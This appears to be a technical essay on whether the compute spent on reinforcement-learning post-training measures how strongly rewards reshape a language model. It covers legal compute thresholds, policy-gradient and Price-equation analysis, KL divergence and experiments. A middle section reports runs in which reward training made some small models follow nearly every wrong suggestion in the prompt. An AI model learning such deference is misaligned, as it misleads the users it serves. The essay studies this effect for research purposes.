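American state laws give less detail. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The statute doesn't specify which parts of reinforcement learning count. The most natural reading includes rollouts, and probably scoring, but a developer could argue for counting only the updates.

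New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations and required the compute to cost more than $100 million. It separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it close to California's law. Neither state specified how to count rollouts. Including or excluding them could decide whether the law applies to a model just below 10^26 operations, as some of the Claude models of 2026 may be.

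### One run under every rule

To compare the rules, consider a company that uses reinforcement learning to further train another firm's 10-billion-parameter model. The model was pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOPs. The company generates 100 million rollouts, about as many as in the Beam run, averaging 18,000 tokens each. A frozen reward model, also with 10 billion parameters, processes all of them. The company then trains on a third of the tokens, once each.

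The company also trained the reward model, tested the policy's capabilities and abandoned some pilot runs. In the table, N is 10 billion, and the figure for the pilot runs is an assumption.

| Item | Tokens (trillions) | FLOPs per token | FLOPs (× 10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates | 0.6 | 6N | 3.6 |
| Generating the rollouts used in training | 0.6 | 2N | 1.2 |
| Generating the discarded rollouts | 1.2 | 2N | 2.4 |
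| Scoring all rollouts | 1.8 | 2N | 3.6 |
| Recomputing activations | 0.6 | 2N | 1.2 |
| Training the reward model | 0.05 | 6N | 0.3 |
| Evaluating capabilities | 0.05 | 2N | 0.1 |
| Abandoned pilot runs | – | – | 2.0 |

The next table gives the total under each rule, with a range where the wording does not make clear whether an item counts. The table omits the hardware-based estimate that Erben and colleagues would average with their figure.

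| Rule | What counts | Total (× 10^22) | Share of the original model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula 6PD | Updates | 3.6 | 20% |
| European Commission, ordinary model | Updates; rollouts and scoring unclear | 3.6 to 10.8 | 20% to 60% |
| European Commission, cumulative | Updates and all rollouts; scoring probably | 7.2 to 10.8 | 40% to 60% |
| Frontier Model Forum | Updates; no recomputation or pilot runs; the rest not addressed | 3.6 to 11.2 | 20% to 62% |
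| Erben and colleagues | Updates, rollouts and scoring | 10.8 | 60% |
| California and New York | Updates; rollouts, scoring and recomputation not specified | 3.6 to 12.0 | 20% to 67% |
| Casper and colleagues | Everything | 14.4 | 80% |

The widest count is four times the narrowest for the same run and final weights. Scoring with reward models takes as many FLOPs as the updates, so the lack of guidance on whether to count it leaves a large amount of compute that could be included or excluded.

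### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The count affects whether the company in this example takes on a provider's legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an ordinary model, the duties cover only the modification. The company would have to document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

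A third of the original's compute is 6.0 × 10^22 FLOPs. The company is below that if only updates count, and above it if rollouts count too. At this trained fraction, counting rollouts changes the outcome whenever the trained tokens amount to between a sixth and a third of the original's pre-training tokens, and here they amount to a fifth. The range would narrow to between a quarter and a third if the trainer used every generated token, and widen to between a thirteenth and a third if it used a tenth of them.

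The original is an ordinary model, so the Commission's first definition applies. The narrow reading of "directly contributing", which excludes discarded rollouts, seems more likely, because including them would leave little difference between the first definition and cumulative compute. But Erben and colleagues read almost the same words more broadly, so the company can't be sure the narrow reading is right.

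If the original posed systemic risk, the cumulative definition would apply, and a run with the same proportions would pass the threshold at 40% or more. (The original's synthetic data would count too, which would raise the threshold somewhat.) The company would have all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. A company could therefore use the same recipe on two models and become a provider for only one.

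Two other provisions could change the result. If the company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary model becomes a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22, which the company exceeds even if only updates count. The 30% margin could instead put the company below the original threshold. If rollouts count and the true total is 7.2 × 10^22, an honest estimate of 5.6 × 10^22 is within the Commission's margin and below that threshold.

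The Commission's April 2025 draft used a third of a fixed threshold, about 3 × 10^21 FLOPs for ordinary models. This run's updates alone are more than ten times that. The Commission switched to a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It expects few companies to reach the new threshold at present.

### What the thresholds are for

These rules use compute as a proxy for capability. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and chose it partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities, once better measures are ready. Erben and colleagues want to use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention. Casper and colleagues also want the compute measure to be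 hard to manipulate.

None of these rules is presented as a measure of how strongly a reward changes a policy. The Commission's rule about discarded data comes closest, because the total rises with the number of samples a developer rejects. But generating 100 samples takes the same compute whether the developer keeps the 10 with the highest scores or picks 10 at random.

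## What selection pressure is and which part of the compute could track it

Choosing 10 samples out of 100 by score pushes the policy towards higher reward, while choosing them at random doesn't. The two cases differ in the covariance between an answer's score and how much more likely training makes that answer. Defining selection pressure as this covariance gives it an exact meaning and lets us check whether each part of the compute tracks it.

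### The policy gradient as a covariance

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which is the gradient of that average. Because the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), the result is itself an average over the policy's own answers:

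gradient = E[ r(y) × ∇log π(y) ]

E stands for the average, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make answer y more likely. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and ∇log π(y) averages to zero. When one of two factors averages to zero, the average of their product is their covariance:

gradient = Cov( r(y), ∇log π(y) )

Adding 10 to every reward therefore changes nothing, which is why GRPO can subtract the group's mean. If every answer gets the same reward, the gradient is zero.

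If a policy's only parameter is the log-odds of a correct answer, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient of expected reward is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The gradient is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, but a rollout of a given length takes the same FLOPs in all three cases.

### The Price equation

Biologists have used nearly the same expression since 1970, when George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for a language model's training step:

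change in average trait = Cov( ω, s ) + E[ ω × Δs ]

Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if answers with more of the trait became more likely. The other term covers changes in a given answer's trait score. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the policy wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network.

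If the trait is the reward, the average reward rises by Cov(ω, r). For a small step, ω is 1 plus a term proportional to the learning rate and to ∇log π(y), so the policy gradient step gives the largest covariance of any step its size.

The equation also covers traits that nobody rewarded. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears. Soubki and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic with another person's suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the condition. Every run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight rollouts per question.

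When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the trained models ignored wrong ones. When they were right at least half the time, five of the nine runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. All runs used the same reward rule and number of rollouts, and even runs with equally accurate suggestions had different outcomes. The summed covariances matched the average measured change to within 0.016.

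The equation is true by definition, so that accuracy is less impressive than it looks. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls it an accounting correspondence, not a law of how things evolve, and Soubki and colleagues likewise say that it attributes changes after the fact and can't forecast them. It measures selection but doesn't predict how much selection a given amount of compute will produce.

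### Steps, learning rate and the KL penalty

A prediction needs a model of how the policy moves. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses the natural policy gradient, a version of the method whose steps depend on the answers' probabilities and not on how the weights encode them. Leaving out noise, each answer's probability changes at the rate

α × π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward )

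where α is the learning rate. Biologists call this replicator dynamics. Answers with above-average reward gain probability in proportion to how common they already are. After t steps with fixed rewards, the solution is

π after t steps ∝ π at the start × exp( α t r(y) )

Training with a KL penalty leads to the same form. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

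E[ r(y) ] − β × KL( π ‖ reference )

The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y) / reference(y) ) over answers that the trained policy writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical. At 1 nat, the trained policy's answers are typically 2.7 times as likely under it as under the reference model. (One nat is 1.44 bits.) The best possible policy for this objective reweights each of the reference model's answers:

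best π ∝ reference × exp( r(y) / β )

So a weak penalty (small β) has the same effect as many steps or a high learning rate, with 1/β in place of αt. The table applies the formula to a pass-or-fail reward on a prompt that the reference model solves 20% of the time.

| αt, or 1/β | Pass rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.45 |
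| 10 | 99.98% | 1.61 |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 1.61 |

Doubling the number of steps, which takes steps times learning rate from 10 to 20, doubles the compute and moves the policy by about 0.002 nats. A pass-or-fail reward can't move the policy further than log(1/p) from its starting point, where p is the starting probability of a correct answer. Here that limit is log 5. At the limit, all the probability is on correct answers, which all get the same reward. The number of steps also matters only when multiplied by the learning rate, so twice as many steps at half the learning rate would lead to the same policy with twice the compute.

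In real training, however, the system estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, the optimiser rescales it, and a change to the weights that helps on one prompt also affects others. Some developers also control the distance directly. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes an early method that raises β when the KL divergence is above a target and lowers it when it is below, so that different runs use the same "KL budget". Once a run using this method reaches the target, training longer doesn't move the model further from the reference model. Most current recipes that keep the penalty use a small fixed β.

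### What 64 times as many samples buy

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, is the simplest case in which more sampling does mean more selection. The usual formula for the KL divergence between the kept answers and ordinary ones is

log n − (n − 1)/n

Going from n = 4 to n = 256 takes 64 times as much generation and scoring, but the value given by the formula rises only about sevenfold, from 0.64 to 4.55 nats. After the first few samples, each doubling of the compute adds about 0.7 nats. If the developer then trains the policy on the kept answers, the update takes the same compute for either n, since there is still one answer per prompt. In this case, the pressure grows roughly with the logarithm of the sampling compute and can't be tracked by the update compute.

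Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. However large n becomes, the most the best-of-n policy can do is always give the good answer, which puts it at a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula is close to the truth if the scorer never gives ties and each answer is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n samples. These conditions fit long answers scored by a reward model much better than pass-or-fail checks.

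The logarithmic growth also depends on the direction of measurement, because KL divergence isn't symmetric. The formula averages over the selected policy's answers, but one can also average over the reference model's answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n for that direction, which grows almost in proportion to the compute.

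| n | Limit by the usual formula (nats) | Two equally likely answers (nats) | Limit in the reverse direction (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 12 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 59 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.69 | 249 |

The reverse direction gives large values because best-of-256 almost never produces the low-scoring answers that the reference model often gives. These values may be more relevant for judging how thoroughly a reward has removed certain behaviour.

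### One bit per verdict

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. With a pass rate of p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which reaches 1 only when p is 50%. It is 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.08 bits at either 1% or 99%. The limit also assumes a verdict without errors that one couldn't have predicted from other verdicts.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from an AI company on cheaper fine-tuning, uses this limit to estimate how much a model can absorb. One run had about 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each, so the model could absorb at most 320,000 bits. At an average pass rate of 80%, the limit would have been 231,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million rollouts, so it could absorb at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte.

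These limits apply to averages. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the average verdict carries about 0.01 bits, but the one success carries about 10. The limits also apply only to how finely the rewards can specify the final policy. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate, the number of passes and the network. For example, a developer could flip a coin, which yields one bit, and release either of two completely different models depending on the result.

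### Testing each part of the compute

A training run can use its usual compute for generation, scoring and updates without any selection taking place. Suppose a bug makes the scoring program return 1 for every answer. With GRPO, every group is a zero-gradient group, so the reward doesn't move the policy. Without a baseline such as the group mean, a constant reward would push the policy in random directions that cancel out only on average. Generation and scoring still take their usual compute, and so do the updates unless the software skips zero-gradient groups.

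Normal runs contain some zero-gradient groups too. In *sGPO*, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid them by sampling each problem eight times before training. They dropped problems that the policy solved more than three quarters of the time, kept a tenth of those it never solved, and gave harder problems larger groups. Training a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way took 8.9 × 10^18 FLOPs, including the initial sampling, against 22.3 × 10^18 for DAPO, with similar accuracy. This shows a similar gain in reward for 40% of the compute, but not necessarily equal selection pressure, because the two trained policies may differ in other ways.

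Suppose a developer training an 8-billion-parameter policy replaces a judge of the same size with a 72-billion-parameter judge that gives exactly the same scores. The run's compute rises from 10N to 26N FLOPs per token, but the advantages and updates stay the same. In practice, developers use a larger judge because they want some of the scores to change, and those changes alter what the policy learns. But a short program that compares final answers can apply as much selection pressure with almost no compute.

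Changing the learning rate changes the effect of the updates but not their FLOPs. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to set the rate for larger batches, starting from 10⁻⁶ at 1,024 rollouts. At 8,192 rollouts, the rate is 10⁻⁶ if it stays constant, 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ if it grows with the square root of the batch size and 8 × 10⁻⁶ if it grows in proportion to the batch size. The square-root rule worked best. The proportional rule made training unstable, and training was slower with the constant rate.

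Changing the KL penalty's coefficient, β, takes no extra compute. Removing the penalty lets the policy move further from the reference model and also saves that model's forward pass, so selection pressure can rise while compute falls.

Cheng and colleagues also show that one can infer little about a run's structure from its rollout total. They write sampling compute as problems per batch × rollouts per problem × updates. About a million rollouts could mean 32 problems with 512 rollouts each and 64 updates, or 32 problems with eight rollouts each and 4,096 updates. They found that the best split depends on the budget and the difficulty of the problems, so the two splits aren't interchangeable.

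If the starting policy, prompts, reward and settings are the same, a longer run usually moves the policy further, until the rewards stop varying. Compute for generation, scoring and updates then grows together, so any of the three could stand in for selection pressure, but none of them works across different recipes. Updates on groups with mixed rewards come closest, because that is where the reward acts, but their FLOPs don't measure the size of the step.

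### From a small share to weak pressure

The argument that a small post-training share of compute means weak selection pressure from the reward depends on three steps. Little compute must mean little information from rewards, little information must mean small changes to the weights, and small changes to the weights must mean small changes in behaviour.

Byrnes (2026) makes the most careful version of this argument in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. Even if reinforcement learning took half of the training compute, Byrnes writes, it might provide only 0.01% of the information, and also 0.01% of the changes to the weights unless the learning rates were drastically different. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage capacity per pre-training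 token. If pre-training supplied that much information per token and a 10,000-token rollout supplied one bit, a pre-training token would supply 30,000 times as much information as a rollout token.

Inferring information from compute is the soundest step, but it requires the number and length of the rollouts, which the post-training share of compute alone doesn't provide. The share's denominator also includes pre-training compute. If a developer pre-trained the base model on twice as much text and then ran the same reinforcement learning, with a similar effect, the share would fall by nearly half.

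The inference from bits to weight changes is weaker. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that training on a successful rollout works much like pre-training on the same text, since every token contributes to the gradient. A single bit decides the sign of the update, but the update can be as large as the learning rate allows. The commenter later noted that the comparison gives very different results per token and per rollout.

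The argument fails most clearly where it infers a small change in behaviour from a small change in weights. Thinking Machines trained only about 3 million added parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model, using the smallest possible LoRA, and reached the same reward as training all the weights. Beren Millidge notes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that a small distance between two sets of weights can be a large distance between two policies, especially in large models. Each arithmetic run with suggested answers had 12,800 rollouts, so at most 12,800 bits (1.6 kilobytes) of reward, and that was enough to make some models follow nearly every wrong suggestion. These runs used a very small model on an easy task, but they show that the inference isn't valid in general.

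Millidge's main objection is that some bits matter more than others. Pre-training mostly teaches a model to predict tokens that are irrelevant to the task, whereas a reward carries information only about success. Another commenter on Byrnes's post applies this to alignment, arguing that knowing what pastry a particular bakery sells takes up information but hardly matters for safety, while a model's goals might take very little information to describe.

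Byrnes doesn't draw the conclusion about weak pressure in the post, which is about where capabilities come from. Byrnes credits reinforcement learning with large practical gains, but expects more of it to dilute the humanlike decency that models get from imitating people, and considers it a bad sign for alignment that a comparatively small amount has already caused obvious problems. Byrnes also recommends Millidge's essay as complementary.

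The same post contains a better way to compare the two stages, which Byrnes calls bits of selection. In a made-up example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from practically nothing to 0.1%, which takes 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it from 0.1% to 90%, which takes only about 10 bits but turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. By this count, reinforcement learning accounts for 3% of the bits, 300 times its 0.01% share of the information.

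Millidge agrees that reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model language from scratch and needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. The information in rewards limits how much new material they can add to a model. Selecting strongly among things the model can already do takes far fewer bits than adding new material.

Anthropic's *persona selection model* depends on this distinction. It holds that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters a model learned to imitate in pre-training. In the longer version, Anthropic says that researchers understand very poorly how far post-training only draws out existing abilities, and cites evidence on both sides. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models that Donoway and colleagues fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Even if post-training added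 no new abilities, it could still select very strongly among the characters.

### From a large share to strong pressure

Using a larger share of compute for reinforcement learning also doesn't necessarily mean that the reward has come to dominate the model. In 2016, Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* remarks that, for agents, reinforcement learning may now take up more of the compute than that comparison suggests.

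A large share can also result from long rollouts, hard problems that yield nothing but failures, or an oversized judge. It may reflect economics too. As one commenter on Byrnes's post argues, companies move compute between the two stages until the last unit is worth about the same in each. If 20% goes to reinforcement learning, that indicates the value of a little more of it, and very little about its total effect. (Byrnes had the 20% from someone's guess.)

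Anthropic expects that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less like the characters from pre-training. Its researchers add that, although post-training grew substantially during 2025, they have "not intuitively found" their account of models as characters to predict behaviour any worse. This impression is weak evidence, and it concerns only whether models still act like characters. A reward could have changed which character they act like without anyone counting that as a failure of the account.

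Scores can mislead in a similar way, because reasoning models also write more before they answer. *How well does RL scale*, also by Ord, finds that the extra writing accounts for most of the gain from the first reasoning models, while better reasoning at a fixed length accounts for a smaller part.

Distillation can expose a model to the effects of selection pressure that its own compute count leaves out entirely. If one company trains a model with reinforcement learning and publishes its reasoning, another can fine-tune on that text and report no reinforcement learning compute. Byrnes suggests counting the second model as a product of reinforcement learning anyway, because the first company's rewards shaped the text. A large share of compute spent on reinforcement learning makes strong selection pressure possible and, since developers try not to waste compute, probably somewhat more likely,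 but a small share doesn't rule it out.

### What KL divergence misses

KL divergence measures the movement itself, so it passes the tests that compute fails. It has serious problems of its own.

KL divergence from the starting policy measures how far training moved the policy, but not in which direction. If a model starts out agreeing with users 50% of the time, a reward for agreeing could raise that rate to 90%, and a reward for contradicting them could lower it to 10%. Both trained policies would be 0.37 nats from the starting policy.

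KL divergence also depends on the prompts, since Beirami and colleagues define it in practice as an average over some set of them. A policy that moves 5 nats on maths problems and not at all elsewhere has a KL divergence of 0.05 nats if maths makes up 1% of the set. Another commenter on Byrnes's post passes on a researcher's summary that post-trained models stay close to their base models on pre-training text. Anthropic also saw this when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. The model continued the request as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might.

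But Anthropic also found exceptions outside the chat format. In one test, the text described a coin flip that would decide between a probability exercise and a script for poisoning a water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's side of the text, it gave 88% probability to the outcome that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Across many such tests, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A change like this would barely affect an average over ordinary web text.

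Harmless changes of style count fully toward KL divergence. If the reference model starts 1% of its answers with a certain sentence and the trained policy always does, that change alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-256 sampling moves the policy no further than that. KL divergence also adds up over tokens, so a shift of 0.001 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 10,000-token answer.

A policy can drift without any selection. If the scorer assigns passes and fails at random, most groups have mixed rewards, so the trainer makes nonzero updates. These updates have no consistent relation to the answers and partly cancel, but the policy still tends to drift from the reference model. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* models this drift as a diffusion term alongside the replicator term. The diffusion term grows with the learning rate and the noise in the rewards.

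### Other measures

The reward gained during training does have a direction, and random rewards wouldn't raise it on average. But it stops rising once the policy succeeds nearly every time, and it doesn't measure side effects. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model through 20 steps of maths training. Most of the change in the features linked to reward had happened by about the fifth step, while accuracy kept improving.

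With GRPO, the variance of advantages is nearly useless as a measure of selection pressure, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes it exactly 1 in every group with mixed rewards and 0 in every other group. The variance of the raw rewards is better, because in the idealised replicator model the average reward rises at a rate of α times that variance. However, it can't be used to tell real verdicts from random ones, which have as much variance.

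Counting pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to the same prompt at least excludes groups with zero gradient. A group of eight answers contains 7 such informative comparisons if one answer is correct and 16 if four are. The count measures how many times the reward could favor one answer over another, but not how large the resulting updates were. The size of the weight change does reflect the size of the updates, but the LoRA results show that it does not reliably predict how much the model's behavior changes.

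The table shows how each measure responds to the test cases, for GRPO with no KL penalty and a trainer that processes every rollout. The last row is the selection term of the Price equation.

| Measure | Constant reward | Larger judge, same verdicts | Higher learning rate | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| KL divergence from the start | Zero | Unchanged | Usually rises | Above zero |
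| Reward gained | Zero | Unchanged | Usually rises, if training is stable | About zero |
| Variance of advantages | Zero | Unchanged | Unchanged at first | As high as with real rewards |
| Informative comparisons | Zero | Unchanged | Unchanged at first | Many, though meaningless |
| Size of weight change | Zero | Unchanged | Usually rises | Above zero |
| Covariance with a chosen trait | Zero | Unchanged | Usually rises | About zero on average |

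The covariance measures selection pressure best, if one knows which traits to look for. Combined with the KL divergence on a stated set of prompts, it would show how far the policy moved and towards which traits. Both measures require saved versions of the policy and the probabilities that each version gives to the same answers, so neither can be calculated from a compute record.

Estimating the covariance can also take more compute than training. In the arithmetic runs, each update used 128 rollouts, and Soubki and colleagues sampled another 2,048 to estimate the covariance for that update.

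## Experiments that vary compute and selection separately

The best test of whether selection pressure varies with compute would change one while holding the other fixed, and measure how far and in what direction the policy moved. Few experiments do all of this. Most report reward or test accuracy, which measure what the trained model can do but not how strongly the reward changed its behaviour.

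### One budget, divided differently

In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao kept total FLOPs roughly fixed and looked for the best way to divide them among generation, scoring and updates. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using GRPO, LoRA and only two rollouts per prompt. They report that, for the 3-billion-parameter policy, the runs with the highest reward used about 72% of their reinforcement learning FLOPs for updates when rules assigned the reward, and about 44% when a process reward model did. The process reward model had 7 billion parameters and scored the steps of a solution as well as its result.

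These look like two different optimal recipes, but the counting method almost fixes both numbers in advance. With a LoRA update at about 85% of the usual 6N, 2N for generation and each rollout used once, the update fraction with a rule-based reward is

0.85 × 6 / (2 + 0.85 × 6) ≈ 0.72

Adding a 7-billion-parameter reward model to a 3-billion-parameter policy lowers the fraction to 0.43. The constants 2 and 6 are an assumption, but they reproduce the published figures closely. Training for more steps doesn't change the fraction, because each step needs its own rollouts. Changing the size of the LoRA matrices across the tested range changes the fraction by less than 0.01. So the experiment varied the length of training and the size of the LoRA matrices much more than it varied the fraction.

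The best setting also depended on the evaluation. Accuracy on 500 test problems was usually highest at the setting with the most updates, while a judge model rated the reasoning highest at a middle setting. The best accuracies for the five reward types ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%, and with 500 problems each has a standard error of about 2 points. When Wilhelm and Kao compared several models for predicting a run's reward, one that ignored the split had the lowest average error. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the best split. They provide no evidence about selection pressure, because Wilhelm and Kao recorded rewards and scores but not how far the policies moved.

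### More rollouts or more updates

Cheng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per update. Their trainer used every rollout, so generation and updates grew together. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. The main experiments used groups of 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem. The starting model solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the hard ones at most 6.25%.

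Small groups gave the highest reward on unseen problems at low budgets, and the best group size increased with the budget. On the easy set it levelled off at about 512 rollouts per problem, and 2,048 did no better. On the hard set it levelled off sooner, and runs with 512 ended with a lower reward than runs with fewer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that large groups use too much compute on problems the policy almost never solves, leaving less for updates on problems it sometimes solves.

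These results are mainly about capability, but one comparison bears on selection pressure. At the same total number of rollouts, training with groups of 8 left more problems with a pass rate near zero than training with groups of 128, which spread the improvement more evenly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which an update that helps on one problem undoes progress on another. At equal sampling compute, then, how strongly the reward changed the policy's answers to a given problem depended on group size.

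The comparison between easy and hard problems is confounded because the recipe for easy problems included a KL penalty and a bonus for varied answers, and the recipe for hard problems had neither.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared 5 with 64 rollouts per problem on a 1-billion-parameter model, continuing each run until its validation accuracy stopped improving. The policy learned faster per step with 64 rollouts, but each step generated about 13 times as many rollouts. Using 5 rollouts was more efficient per FLOP, especially on hard problems. Both settings ended at similar accuracy despite using very different amounts of compute, although the policies may still have differed. Cheng and colleagues found higher final rewards with larger groups of rollouts, perhaps because their models or problems were different.

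Two other runs in the same paper are more informative about selection. Both started from a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pre-training and used the same recipe, with equal compute and an identical reward rule but different random seeds. Their training rewards were almost identical, but the resulting policies performed quite differently on test problems. One improved substantially, while the other barely improved with a single attempt and got worse with 32 attempts. On validation problems, the second policy earned only 10% of the reward, all of it for correct formatting. This sensitivity to the seed had disappeared by 10 billion tokens of pre-training.

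The starting policy also affected what the reward selected. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained checkpoint, the policy became more likely to solve a problem both on the first attempt and within 32 attempts. When they first fine-tuned the checkpoint on written solutions, reinforcement learning still raised first-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered success within 32 attempts. In that case, the policy became more reliable on some problems but less likely to solve others at all.

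### Choosing what to train on

A developer can also change selection by choosing which problems or rollouts to train on. Sudalairaj and colleagues sampled problems before training. Besides the 60% saving on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, this cut total FLOPs by about two thirds on a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They compared it with two methods that make adjustments during training. GRESO, which tends to skip problems whose earlier rollouts all received the same reward, saved 2%. Knapsack RL, which gives some problems more rollouts than others, saved 10%.

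Their method gives a problem with pass rate p a group of about 1/p rollouts, between two and eight, so that one success per group is likely. The reason is that if c of the G rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of

√((G − c) / c)

which is largest when c is 1. But this compares groups of the same size, and small groups often contain no mixture of right and wrong answers. At a pass rate of 50%, the rule assigns two rollouts, and half of all such groups are zero-gradient groups. The average size of the advantage, ignoring its sign, is then 0.5 per rollout, against 0.93 with groups of eight. So at this pass rate the reward pushes less per rollout under the cheaper method.

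Part of the saving must come from the method's other features, which include dropping easy problems and ordering the rest from easy to hard. Sudalairaj and colleagues changed all of these features at once in the main comparison.

Training on a few of many rollouts separates selection from compute more cleanly. Suppose the policy generates 16 rollouts for a problem it solves 10% of the time, a program scores all of them, and the trainer uses four. If it picks the four at random, they include both a right and a wrong answer 34% of the time. If it always includes a right answer when there is one, that rises to 81%. Generation, scoring and updates take the same FLOPs in both cases, but the second method produces more than twice as many groups in which the reward can favor right answers over wrong ones.

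### Rewards that contain no information

The most direct experiments keep the training procedure fixed and change the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five reward rules. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | An answer gets 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
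|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | It matches the known solution | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | It matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Changing the probability of a reward to 0.1%, 30% or 70% gave similar gains at different speeds. With a probability of zero, every group was a zero-gradient group and the model didn't change, so the gain did come from the updates. (The incorrect-label run is a less clean comparison, because it used only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong.)

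Random rewards helped Qwen much more than Llama and OLMo 2 models, which mostly stayed flat or got worse. Even for Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the models. The other rewards changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues point to this Qwen model's tendency to reason by writing Python code that it can't run. Before training, 65% of its answers included such code, and those were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 90%. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, that increase would have raised the score by about 8 points, and an increase to 100% by 11.5. So more frequent code can explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain. The rest must come from changes in accuracy within each type of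 answer.

Random rewards can't themselves favour code over prose. In the paper's 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which cuts off a token's reward gradient once its probability has moved by a set margin. With the usual margin of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, but it reaches the limit at 72% when it falls. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2% or 0.8%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down about equally often, so clipping stops more of the downward pushes on likely tokens. Over many updates, this reinforces the outputs the policy already favours.

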